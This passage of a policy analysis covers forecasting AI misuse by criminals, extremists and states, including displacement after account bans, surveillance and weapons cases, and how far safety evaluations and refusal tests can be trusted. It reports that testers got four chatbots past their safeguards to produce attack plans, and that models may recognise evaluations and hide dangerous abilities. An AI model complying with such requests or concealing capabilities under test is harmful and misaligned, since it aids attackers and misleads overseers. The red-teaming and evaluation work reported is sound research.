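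The two forecasts share a deadline, so they don't indicate whether criminals or states will adopt AI first. The first could also come true without settling that question, because a gang, a government, or a gang paid by a government might carry out a ransomware attack on a power grid. The second is arguably close to true already, because the Russian group that Anthropic caught had automated much of its work, from building malware to sending phishing emails. That looks like routine use by at least one state group.

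The NCSC has sometimes been cautious about the pace of change. In May 2025 it judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Four months later the Chinese campaign came fairly close to full automation, closer than a reader might have expected. It did not contradict the judgement, because people still approved the most important steps. But it is a reason to treat 2028 as a late date for planning.

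In January 2024 the NCSC expected criminal and commercial markets to supply better AI tools to both criminals and states. If most tools spread this way, both groups get them from the same sellers, and the appearance of a new product on the market would be a better warning sign than its first use by criminals. The trade in stolen AI access fits this forecast, although the most capable state groups in the table built their own systems.

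For states, the NCSC also looks at intent and ability, which an analyst can assess without knowing what criminals are doing. Constantin reports that the NCSC names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and says China highly likely has the intent to do so. The NCSC also describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people, which Britain and the EU blamed on the FSB. A government that is already attacking power grids can think of using AI without seeing criminals do it first. To forecast when it will use AI, an analyst should ask which models its hackers can get and whether those models are capable enough for such attacks.

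## Correcting for displacement after enforcement

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Google had disabled the accounts behind Xanthorox, an AI service advertised to criminals. An analyst who had been counting its customers might then have seen the number drop. She couldn't have known from the drop alone whether they had given up, bought a rival product or downloaded a model to run themselves. If she assumed they had quit when they had moved, she would have lowered her forecast of extremist and state misuse only because she could no longer observe the criminals. She therefore has to correct for how enforcement changes what she can observe as well as what offenders do.

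### How offenders respond

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of their crimes. If an AI company bans a fraudster, he might wait a month, move to another company's model, target pensioners instead of businesses, go back to writing his own scripts, or give up fraud and sell stolen data. Some researchers add a sixth form, in which a new offender takes the place of an arrested one. Guerette calls this replacement, because nobody has moved, but it matters just as much to an analyst tracking total misuse.

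In diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, crime also falls in places or forms that enforcement didn't target, because offenders overestimate how far the crackdown reaches or decide that the rewards no longer justify the effort. If one AI company bans a group of fraudsters, for example, other fraudsters may assume that every company is watching and stop using chatbots.

Displacement can still leave the public better off. In Guerette's example, one area has 100 fewer crimes and a neighbouring area has 50 more, a net fall of 50. He calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones. A fraudster who switches from a leading model to a weaker one may cheat fewer people. But if he runs the weaker model on his own computer, the analyst can no longer see his activity, which can weaken early warning even if fewer people are cheated.

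### Evidence from ordinary crime

Crime sometimes moves elsewhere when it becomes harder to commit, but this displacement is not inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime, such as better security in shops. Across more than 570 checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a direct comparison of sizes, the displaced crime was, on average, smaller than the reduction.

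The results vary by form of displacement. When researchers checked whether crime had moved to other places, they found diffusion more often than displacement (37% against 23%). When they checked for changes of method, they found displacement more often (22% against 12%). They made only 49 checks for changes of method, so that difference may be due to chance. It is still relevant here because a move from a company's chatbot to an open-weight model is arguably a change of method.

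These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and the review left out targeted police operations. Guerette partly fills that gap with a review of policing in crime hot spots. Five of its studies looked for displacement, none found a substantial amount nearby, and four found possible diffusion. He also warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

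Banned AI users are probably more likely to move elsewhere than the average offender in these studies. Guerette expects more displacement when offenders want money, already know of an alternative and can reach it easily. Someone who lives off fraud has the financial motive and can open another chatbot in a few minutes.

### Darknet markets

Online markets let researchers count sellers and sales before and after a police operation, which is hard to do in street markets. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed several darknet drug markets in Operation Onymous. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) examined five large markets, including three that the police had closed, using data from the 41 weeks up to and including the operation and the 21 weeks after it.

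Of the sellers who had worked only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on the two surviving markets after four weeks, and 8% after twelve weeks. Sales, which the researchers estimated from customer reviews, fell for about nine weeks. They fell even on the markets that the police hadn't touched, which is evidence of diffusion. Sales began to recover in January 2015 and eventually rose far above their earlier level. Prices never rose, which suggests that drugs did not become scarce.

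The number of sellers who moved and the number of sales seem to contradict each other. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers matched sellers by name, allowing for small changes in spelling, so a seller who chose a completely new name looked like one who had quit. New sellers may also have replaced some of those who left. An analyst would have concluded from known names that more than nine in ten of these sellers had stopped, but from sales that the trade had recovered within months. The second conclusion is more useful for a forecast, although the timing is approximate because the data came from irregular and incomplete copies of the markets.

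A drop in visible sellers isn't always due to the police. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets between October 2013 and November 2015. It reports that the number of seller names fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation, and by 910 after the administrators of Evolution, then the largest market, shut it down and stole their customers' money.

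Police can also make sellers harder to follow by frightening them. In 2017 they shut the market AlphaBay, and many of its users fled to Hansa, another market, which Dutch police were secretly running. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for the sellers on Dream Market, a large market that stayed open. They found that sellers from Hansa tended to take new identities, which meant giving up the reputations they had built. This hurts the sellers, but it also means that an analyst who counts familiar names will overestimate how many have quit.

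### Services that attack websites for a fee

Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, and DDoS-for-hire services sell them for a few dollars. In December 2018, police seized 15 of these services' web addresses. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks fell for only a few weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service's new address was among the million most popular websites three days after the seizure. The seizures probably left the machines that carried the attack traffic online.

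Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 48 services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, with a median delay of 42 hours.

Visits to the returning services were 80–90% lower than before, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Weekly attacks initially fell in all four of the data sources that Vu and colleagues used, by between about 18% and 50%. The second round of seizures had no clear effect in any of them. The first fall may be partly seasonal, because two of the four sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

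Attacks can move to different kinds of services after different takedowns. In 2018, large surviving services took over much of the lost business. After December 2022, small new services accounted for the recovery, and none won a large share. An analyst who had learned from the first operation to watch the biggest surviving service would have missed most of the recovery after the second.

The longest effect came from advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning people who searched for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. This comparison is better evidence of a real reduction than a fall in one place would be, because Collier and colleagues could compare Britain with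 countries where the adverts didn't run.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorists can change methods too. In January 1973 American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors, and other countries followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model let each type of attack depend on earlier levels of the others, so they could test whether a fall in one type went with a rise in another. Hijackings fell after the screening began, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defences led in the long run to fewer sieges but more assassinations.

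Later research supports only part of this. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined attempted hijackings worldwide and separated terrorists from other hijackers, such as people who wanted to get to Cuba. Detectors and similar measures significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. If that is right, the rise in kidnappings and assassinations may have had little to do with detectors, because terrorists hadn't been forced to give up hijacking. In a 2006 review, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found only seven studies of counter-terrorism measures rigorous enough to include. They agreed that detectors had reduced hijackings and also saw signs of a shift to other attacks. With so few studies, the size of that shift remains uncertain.

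Dugan and colleagues found that the same measure affected criminals and terrorists differently, so if bans drive fraudsters away from a tool, an analyst shouldn't assume that extremists will leave it too. Enders and Sandler's result is a reason to watch for substitutes. If the analyst has forecast that a group will use cloned voices to threaten people, and a new safeguard prevents that, she should check whether the group is making threats with fake images instead.

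### Where banned AI users can go

Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after study of people banned by AI companies. Those people can open a new account, as Boko Haram's AI units sometimes did, or buy access that someone else has stolen or is reselling. The company could catch them again in both cases, because they would still be using its model, but it couldn't if they downloaded an open-weight model instead.

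Offenders may also be easier to find than they claim. Xanthorox's sellers advertised a custom-built AI that ran on their own machines, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. An analyst who believed the advertisement would have recorded a move to private models when customers were still using, perhaps unknowingly, models that companies could monitor. Google acted against the service's supply of AI models and not just its website, so it avoided one weakness of the 2018 seizures. But Gemini was only one of the models behind Xanthorox, and the sellers could look for a replacement.

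According to the same report, criminals buy stolen and resold access because they need it to misuse AI on a large scale and have struggled to build good models of their own. This gives AI companies some power over them, but each ban also creates a possible customer for a reseller.

Bans can also change the mix of people an analyst sees. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), by researchers who worked on the DDoS study, says it would be a win if these services lost their casual teenage users and kept only committed criminals. The average remaining customer would then be more dangerous, even though nobody had become more dangerous. Suppose an AI company detects 100 abusive accounts a month, 34 of them risky, and its bans scare away 40 of the other 66. The risky share rises from 34% to 57% with no increase in risky activity. Anthropic found almost the same rise in its study of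 banned accounts. There is no evidence that casual users leaving caused that rise, but the share alone can't rule it out.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency said these attacks now cost less because automated hacking tools are widely available, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets one program use another, here an AI model.) The hacking tools were originally meant for security professionals who test their clients' defences.

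In the United States, the FBI similarly said on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been attacking organisations worldwide, including governments and police forces, since at least October. It had already warned about an automated hacking tool that various attackers had been using since at least August, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

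The NCSC's account could reflect displacement, since we would expect banned users to turn to open models and illegal resellers. It could also reflect newcomers whom no company has banned and who chose these options just because they are cheap. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| What to measure | If banned users have moved | If misuse has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts that companies detect, with unchanged methods | Fall as attacks through other routes rise | Stay level or rise as well |
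| AI-assisted attacks reported by all victims | Roughly unchanged in total | Rise in total |
| Timing | The rise follows a wave of bans | The rise follows a new model or tool |
| Attackers' servers, payment accounts and targets | Many match those of banned users | Most are new |

The evidence so far suggests growth more than displacement. Displacement alone moves misuse around without adding to it, but organisations in several sectors were reporting more incidents. As Martin reports it, the NCSC didn't link the rise to any bans. AI models were also getting better at hacking, as the agency stressed a week later in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

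Displacement could still explain part of the rise. The NCSC says the automated tools are "noisy", meaning defenders can easily detect them. If some attackers had been using a company's chatbot discreetly and switched to these tools after a ban, visible AI-assisted attacks would have risen even if the number of attackers hadn't. Displacement may also explain why attackers chose open models and resellers.

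AI companies have data that would answer most questions about displacement. They could publish monthly counts of banned accounts, note when their detection methods changed, and estimate how many banned users come back. Incident investigators could record which kind of model an attacker used, when they can tell. If both sets of records included the same identifying details, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, researchers could check how many of the autumn's attackers had been banned earlier in the year.

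### Correcting an indicator

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company detects 100 abusive accounts a month before a wave of bans and 60 a month afterwards. An analyst who takes this at face value will report a 40% fall. If half of the missing 40 have moved out of sight, 80 are still active and misuse has fallen by only 20%. In general:

corrected count = accounts still detected + (share displaced × accounts missing)

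She will rarely know what share moved, so she should try several values. The corrected count ranges from 60 if nobody moved to 100 if everybody did. The formula treats all accounts as equally harmful, but she can adjust for that. If the 20 who moved are using a weaker model and do half as much harm, they count as 10, and the total is 70. If they do 50% more harm because nobody is watching them, they count as 30, and the total is 90.

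This calculation assumes that the company used to catch everyone, which no company does. Suppose it caught half of all abusive users before the bans, so 100 detected accounts represented 200 real ones. If the remaining users then become more careful and it catches only 40% of them, 60 detected accounts represent 150 real ones, and misuse has fallen by 25%, assuming nobody has moved to another service. If it catches only 30%, 60 detected accounts represent 200 real ones, and misuse hasn't fallen.

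The calculation also has to include growth in AI use. Suppose misuse rose by 20% over the same period on similar services that banned nobody. Without the bans, the company could have expected 120 accounts instead of 100. A corrected count of 80 is then 20% lower than before the bans, but a third lower than it would have been without them. The comparison works only if the banned users didn't move to the other services, because their arrival would inflate the 20%. Collier and colleagues used attacks in countries without the British adverts as this kind of comparison.

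In the earlier studies, drug sales on darknet markets fell for about nine weeks, and DDoS attacks took about six weeks to recover. An analyst who measures the effect of a ban after one month may therefore be measuring it when it is largest. She should mark the date of each ban or takedown on her chart and wait at least three months before drawing firm conclusions. Until then, she should give more weight to harm reported by victims than to the number of known offenders. AI users may recover faster than drug sellers did, since they don't need to rebuild a reputation before using another chatbot.

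Displacement also makes the absence of a criminal signal less reassuring. In the cleaner of the two invented cases used earlier to explain likelihood ratios, the absence of a signal cut the chance of extremist misuse from 10% to about 3%. Now suppose that enforcement drives half of the criminal use out of the analyst's sight. She sees a signal for only four of the ten techniques that extremists later misuse, instead of eight, and for nine of the other 90, instead of 18. A signal still has a likelihood ratio of 4, so she should treat new sightings much as she did before. But the techniques without a signal now include six that extremists will misuse and 81 that they won't, so the absence of a signal lowers the chance only to about 7%.

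A displaced offender can also create a false first sighting. If a fraudster who has used one company's AI service for a year moves to an open-weight model, a careless analyst may record a new criminal technique and start waiting for extremists to copy it. She should count the case as new only if the technique has changed.

### Whether takedowns make tools easier for others to get

Closing a criminal service might spread its tools to people who couldn't get them before. Vu and colleagues found that some operators of DDoS services left the business after the 2022 seizures, and that one offered his service's source code for sale. A buyer would own a tool that customers could previously only rent. If the seller of a criminal AI product also offered its source code for sale, a capable extremist group or a government could keep the tool and adapt it.

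Enforcement can also make tools harder for outsiders to find. After the largest hacking forum closed its section for DDoS services in 2016, sellers scattered to separate chat channels. By late 2024 or early 2025, the services had almost vanished from search results. Experienced customers could follow a seller to a new channel, but an extremist with no criminal contacts would have had more trouble finding one.

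The tools behind the autumn attacks reached several kinds of user. The FBI said that criminals and state-sponsored groups were both using the automated tool it had warned about. Google Threat Intelligence Group found another freely available hacking tool both inside Xanthorox and in the activity of a Chinese state group. This fits the NCSC's earlier judgement that the spread of such tools would "highly likely" give more state and non-state attackers the ability to break into computers. But it doesn't show that enforcement caused the spread. The tools reached both criminals and state groups because they were public, and governments could have downloaded them whether or not anyone had banned a criminal.

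Enforcement is more likely to widen access through resellers. If bans bring resellers more customers, the trade can grow, advertise and cut prices, making access easier for anyone else the companies turn away. Whether extremists have bought access this way is unknown. An analyst can look for conditions that would make it likely, such as falling prices, open advertising, and sellers who don't vet buyers or require technical skill. If these conditions appear after a wave of bans, she should raise her forecast most for extremists who want a leading model and keep losing their accounts. State hackers who can build their own systems would gain less, mainly the ability to hide behind someone else's account.

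## Covering misuse that criminal activity does not reveal

Enforcement can push criminals' use of AI out of analysts' sight, but some kinds of misuse would seldom appear among criminals anyway. Criminals have little reason to make nerve agents, compile files on dissidents or win converts to a cause, because these activities are rarely profitable.

An analyst should first ask who could profit from a technique. If nobody could, she should expect no criminal use, whether or not extremists or a state are about to adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she puts the chance of a particular chemical attack within a year at 1%, and that criminals would use the method first in only 2% of cases, whether or not an attack followed. The likelihood ratio for seeing no criminal use is then 0.98 ÷ 0.98, or 1, so she should keep her forecast at 1% even if criminal forums are quiet.

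### Mass-casualty weapons

On 27 June 1994, members of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin from a converted refrigerator truck in Matsumoto. They were trying to kill judges hearing a case against the cult, and eight people died. On 20 March 1995, they released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines, killing 14 people and injuring a thousand or more.

There seems to be no record of a criminal gang using sarin before Aum did, and it is hard to see how one would have profited from it. The precedents came from governments, which had made sarin for decades, and from insurgents. The Tamil Tigers had attacked a Sri Lankan army base with chlorine gas in 1990.

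The best warning of the Tokyo attack was the Matsumoto attack 266 days earlier, but investigators established Aum's responsibility for it only after the Tokyo attack. The police were already investigating the cult, which attacked the subway partly to disrupt the investigation, so anyone watching Aum itself had some grounds for concern. Aum is a single case, remembered because it was so terrible, so it can't show how often such attacks lack a criminal precedent.

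Aum had trained scientists, and a common worry is that AI might let people without such training do similar things. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

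AI may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the stage. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models also date from mid-2025, and better ones were available by the time the trial was published, 180 days after it ended.

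The result is still surprising, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Kenney's view that written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. An analyst who used the AISI result to judge what novices can do would have overestimated the danger they pose.

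But a trial of novices provides little evidence about groups with their own scientists. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins, some of it linked to military or state institutions. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm, because the same work can lead to a treatment or to a weapon. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of one project at a military institute that Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to make a weapon (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

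Even the scientists in a state weapons programme may not know that they are developing weapons. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An analyst therefore shouldn't count the five cases as confirmed examples of state misuse.

Company investigations are a better signal of this kind of misuse than crime is, but treating everything they find as a warning would produce mostly false alarms. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

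AI companies may get a clearer view of conventional weapons development. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic could see this one during development. But this signal depends on the group using a model that somebody monitors, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that it could run without Claude.

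### State surveillance and repression

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic disrupted several operations in which people working for governments used Claude to monitor citizens, exiles and religious minorities. In Mali, one consultant used it to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Two units linked to Iran's security forces used 16 Claude accounts to build surveillance tools and analyse social media, and one unit picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In China, an office that monitors religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts.

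Fraudsters also collect personal information, but they look for people with money. An analyst who watched them would not have learned that the Chinese office was interested in Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese Presbyterians. A government's existing targets are a much better guide. According to The Next Web, Klein said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. The analyst can therefore start with the people a government already watches and ask which parts of the surveillance a model could take over. She can learn this way who is at risk, but not when the government will start using AI.

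The products that surveillance companies market can give early warning of misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the account to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product in February 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. That article gave readers about 40 months' notice of what the company wanted to sell, and the system was still at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it.

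Brochures are imperfect evidence, since a seller may advertise things that don't work, as criminals did with "dark AI", and a government that builds its own system has no need to advertise it. The Malian consultant and S2T presumably worked for money, as criminals do, but the consultant's customer was a government and S2T's customers probably were too, so no criminal market for these systems had to exist first.

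Company reports also cover only part of this activity. The Malian system ran on local models, so banning the consultant didn't switch it off. Anthropic learned about one Chinese police project by accident. The project's engineers thought they were using a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude.

### Ideological propaganda

Propagandists want to change what people believe, which few fraudsters care about. The Islamic State's AI newsreaders, for example, had no close criminal equivalent. Advertising is a better place to look for forerunners of AI propaganda, because advertisers also want to persuade large numbers of strangers.

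In a case Anthropic found in Kenya, somebody used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like ordinary people's spontaneous views. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template to promote shops and consumer brands. Anthropic doesn't say whether the political or commercial posts came first, but an analyst could have learned about the method from Kenyan marketing without looking at any crime.

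Extremists' own channels are an even better signal, because propaganda has to reach an audience. But a post may not show who made it or whether anyone believed it. Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan posts reached real people, and it discovered the operation only after a tip from OpenAI. Analysts should therefore treat a new propaganda technique as evidence of use and look separately for evidence of influence.

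### Criminal uses that stay criminal

Many criminal techniques are useful only for making money or for sexual abuse, and predicting that extremists will adopt them produces false alarms.

In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to continue the conversations. Terrorists and intelligence services would have little use for the credit sales, but they could use believable false personas. Anthropic's report also describes a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to approach people in Syria and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters. Analysts should therefore consider each part of a criminal scheme separately before deciding whether others could use it. They can't tell from these two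 cases who used AI personas first, because the report doesn't date the Syrian approaches precisely.

Separating techniques by purpose can greatly reduce false alarms. In the cleaner of the two invented cases used earlier to explain likelihood ratios, criminal use preceded eight of the ten extremist misuses and gave 18 false alarms, so a technique that criminals used had a 31% chance of later extremist misuse. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 techniques serve only profit or sexual abuse, and that criminals use 12 of these and extremists use none. If the analyst sets all 40 aside in advance, eight correct warnings and six false alarms remain, and the chance rises to 57%.

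She could also set aside the wrong techniques. If she set aside two more that extremists later copied from criminals, she would miss four of the ten misuses instead of two. In 2016 she would probably have set aside ransomware, a year before NotPetya imitated it. She should set a technique aside only if she can't think of how someone who didn't want money could use it or an imitation of it.

Criminal use of AI for sexual abuse is also an uncertain guide to extremist use. Jihadists have no obvious use for AI-generated sexual images, but networks such as 764 do. Nobody knows how often such uses spread beyond crime, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, data on how common they are remain limited.

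### Testing what models can do

Analysts can look at tests of what AI models can do instead of watching criminals. On 1 December 2026, after two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The finding applies to both criminals and states, and it did not depend on a crime having occurred.

These evaluations can be quite realistic. AISI builds simulated computer networks and lets a model try to break in. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reports that in an earlier round of tests, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed it in six of ten attempts. AISI also reports that this version completed a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI had already tested an older version of this model.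 Capability can therefore jump without a new release, and an analyst who watches only for product launches may miss it.

Evaluators can use the same network to measure how capable downloadable models have become. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer published its weights in July 2026. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems.

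Once models regularly solve an evaluation's hardest test, that test can't show how much better the next model is. AISI itself warns against reading any single result as a precise measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed. Evaluations also show only what an attacker could do with the model. If a model's hacking ability improves by the same amount for everyone, the evaluation does little to help an analyst judge whether Iran or a fraud gang will act first.

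### Testing what models will answer

A model may be able to explain how to do something harmful but refuse to do so. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, has built a benchmark to measure how often models refuse. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) covers 27 models and almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses of AI. The models fully refused 57% of the time, but about a third of their responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

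Responses varied widely around the average. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about getting firearms. Their rate of compliance with the same question ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the reason given for asking. 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, so the average is weak evidence about the few services that most people use.

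By October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models, and three in five had failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) explains that a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100, or if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under this strict standard, a model that refused each of 200 such questions with a probability of 99.5% would still have a 63% chance of failing. The standard may be reasonable for a developer, since one answer could be enough for an attacker, but "three in five models failed" doesn't mean that three in five requests succeed.

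The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to a real attempt. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each with one scenario. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced workable attack plans in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a vehicle bomb, one a drone attack on the electrical grid and one a firearms attack on the grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

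GAO's staff got past the safeguards of all four models, though each model resisted at some point. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company examined more than 300 of GAO's requests and found that about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. A persistent user can therefore succeed even if the model usually responds well. But GAO ran only four tests and gave the models different tasks, so its results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic disputed the comparison, and all four companies said their products had since improved.

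Neither organisation measured whether terrorists use these models. Its own staff wrote the requests, so a model's willingness to answer isn't evidence that an extremist has ever asked. A simple formula shows what is missing:

attackers helped = people planning attacks × share who ask a model × share who get a usable answer × share who can act on it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people are planning attacks and half of them ask an AI model for help. A third of those who ask get a usable answer, and a fifth of those can act on it, so AI helps two attackers. It would help four if all 60 asked and none if nobody did. The model's score on a refusal test would be the same in all three cases, because the test measures only how often people who ask get a usable answer. Hong and colleagues' trial bears on how many people can act on an answer, since its participants had models without the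 usual biological safeguards and few of them finished.

Refusal tests can also miss harmful requests that look ordinary. Claude refused when the Iranian units openly asked it to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. A test that used only openly harmful requests would have made Claude seem safer than it was.

These tests are most useful for deciding which models need better safeguards. If a widely used model starts answering more questions about a certain kind of attack, an analyst should slightly raise her forecast for every group that might want to carry one out. She has no reason to raise it more for one group than another unless she knows which model each group uses.

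### Watching ordinary users and extremists themselves

Growth in public use of AI is a better guide than criminal use to how extremists will use it for everyday tasks such as translating, drafting and asking for advice. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more by early 2026. Some of those people will be extremists, regardless of how criminals use AI.

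Public use of chatbots also gives the analyst a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police uncover 20 plots a year and that 30% of people the plotters' age use chatbots for advice. The analyst should then expect about six plots to involve a chatbot, or 12 if public use doubles to 60%. Only a number well above 12, such as 18, would need an explanation other than the growth in public use.

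Local rates of AI use can be a poor guide to extremists' use, because extremists may not resemble the people around them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Boko Haram's trainers came from abroad and brought the laptops with them, so an analyst who relied on such figures would probably have expected the group to adopt AI later than it did.

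Monitoring extremist networks is the most direct approach and can produce evidence of actual use. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. This one case helps more in forecasting what other jihadists might do than thousands of test questions would.

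Arrests and prosecutions also provide evidence late, and *Guardrails Under Test* calls them a "lagging indicator" of what people did months or years earlier. Messaging channels can give earlier evidence, but only of what extremists are willing to discuss there. Boko Haram's AI units apparently worked for years before a researcher persuaded former members to talk. Analysts can shorten the delay by interviewing defectors sooner and asking companies what they have seen, though neither will reveal a careful group that runs its own model.

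### Deciding when to use criminal signals

The table shows when to rely on criminal signals, when to combine them with other signals, and when to ignore them. Ignoring them means the forecast should stay the same whether or not criminals have been seen misusing AI in that way. The ratings are judgements based on a few cases, and an analyst should revise a rating if a group's motives or contacts change.

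| Type of misuse | Criminal signals | What else to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and extortion by 764 and similar groups | Rely on them | The Com's own channels | Shared members may leave almost no lead time |
| Theft and extortion by states that want money | Rely on them for the method, not the date | Company findings on state hackers | The state's activity may look like ordinary crime |
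| Fraud by extremists | Combine them | Recruits who have run online frauds | No well-documented AI case so far |
| Hacking by states | Combine them | Capability evaluations and new AI agents | States may use models that no outsider monitors |
| Cloned voices and faces in threats or propaganda | Combine them | Far-right, nihilistic and state-linked channels | Less useful for jihadists, many of whom avoid realistic faces |
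| Planning violence | Ignore them | Public chatbot use, extremist networks and interviews with defectors | Evidence often arrives after the attack |
| Other ideological propaganda | Ignore them | Extremists' own channels and the marketing trade | Posts don't show whether anyone believed them |
| State surveillance and repression | Ignore them | Existing targets and surveillance vendors | Systems built in-house stay hidden |
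| Mass-casualty weapons | Ignore them | The groups themselves, laboratory trials and company investigations | Harmless research can look the same |
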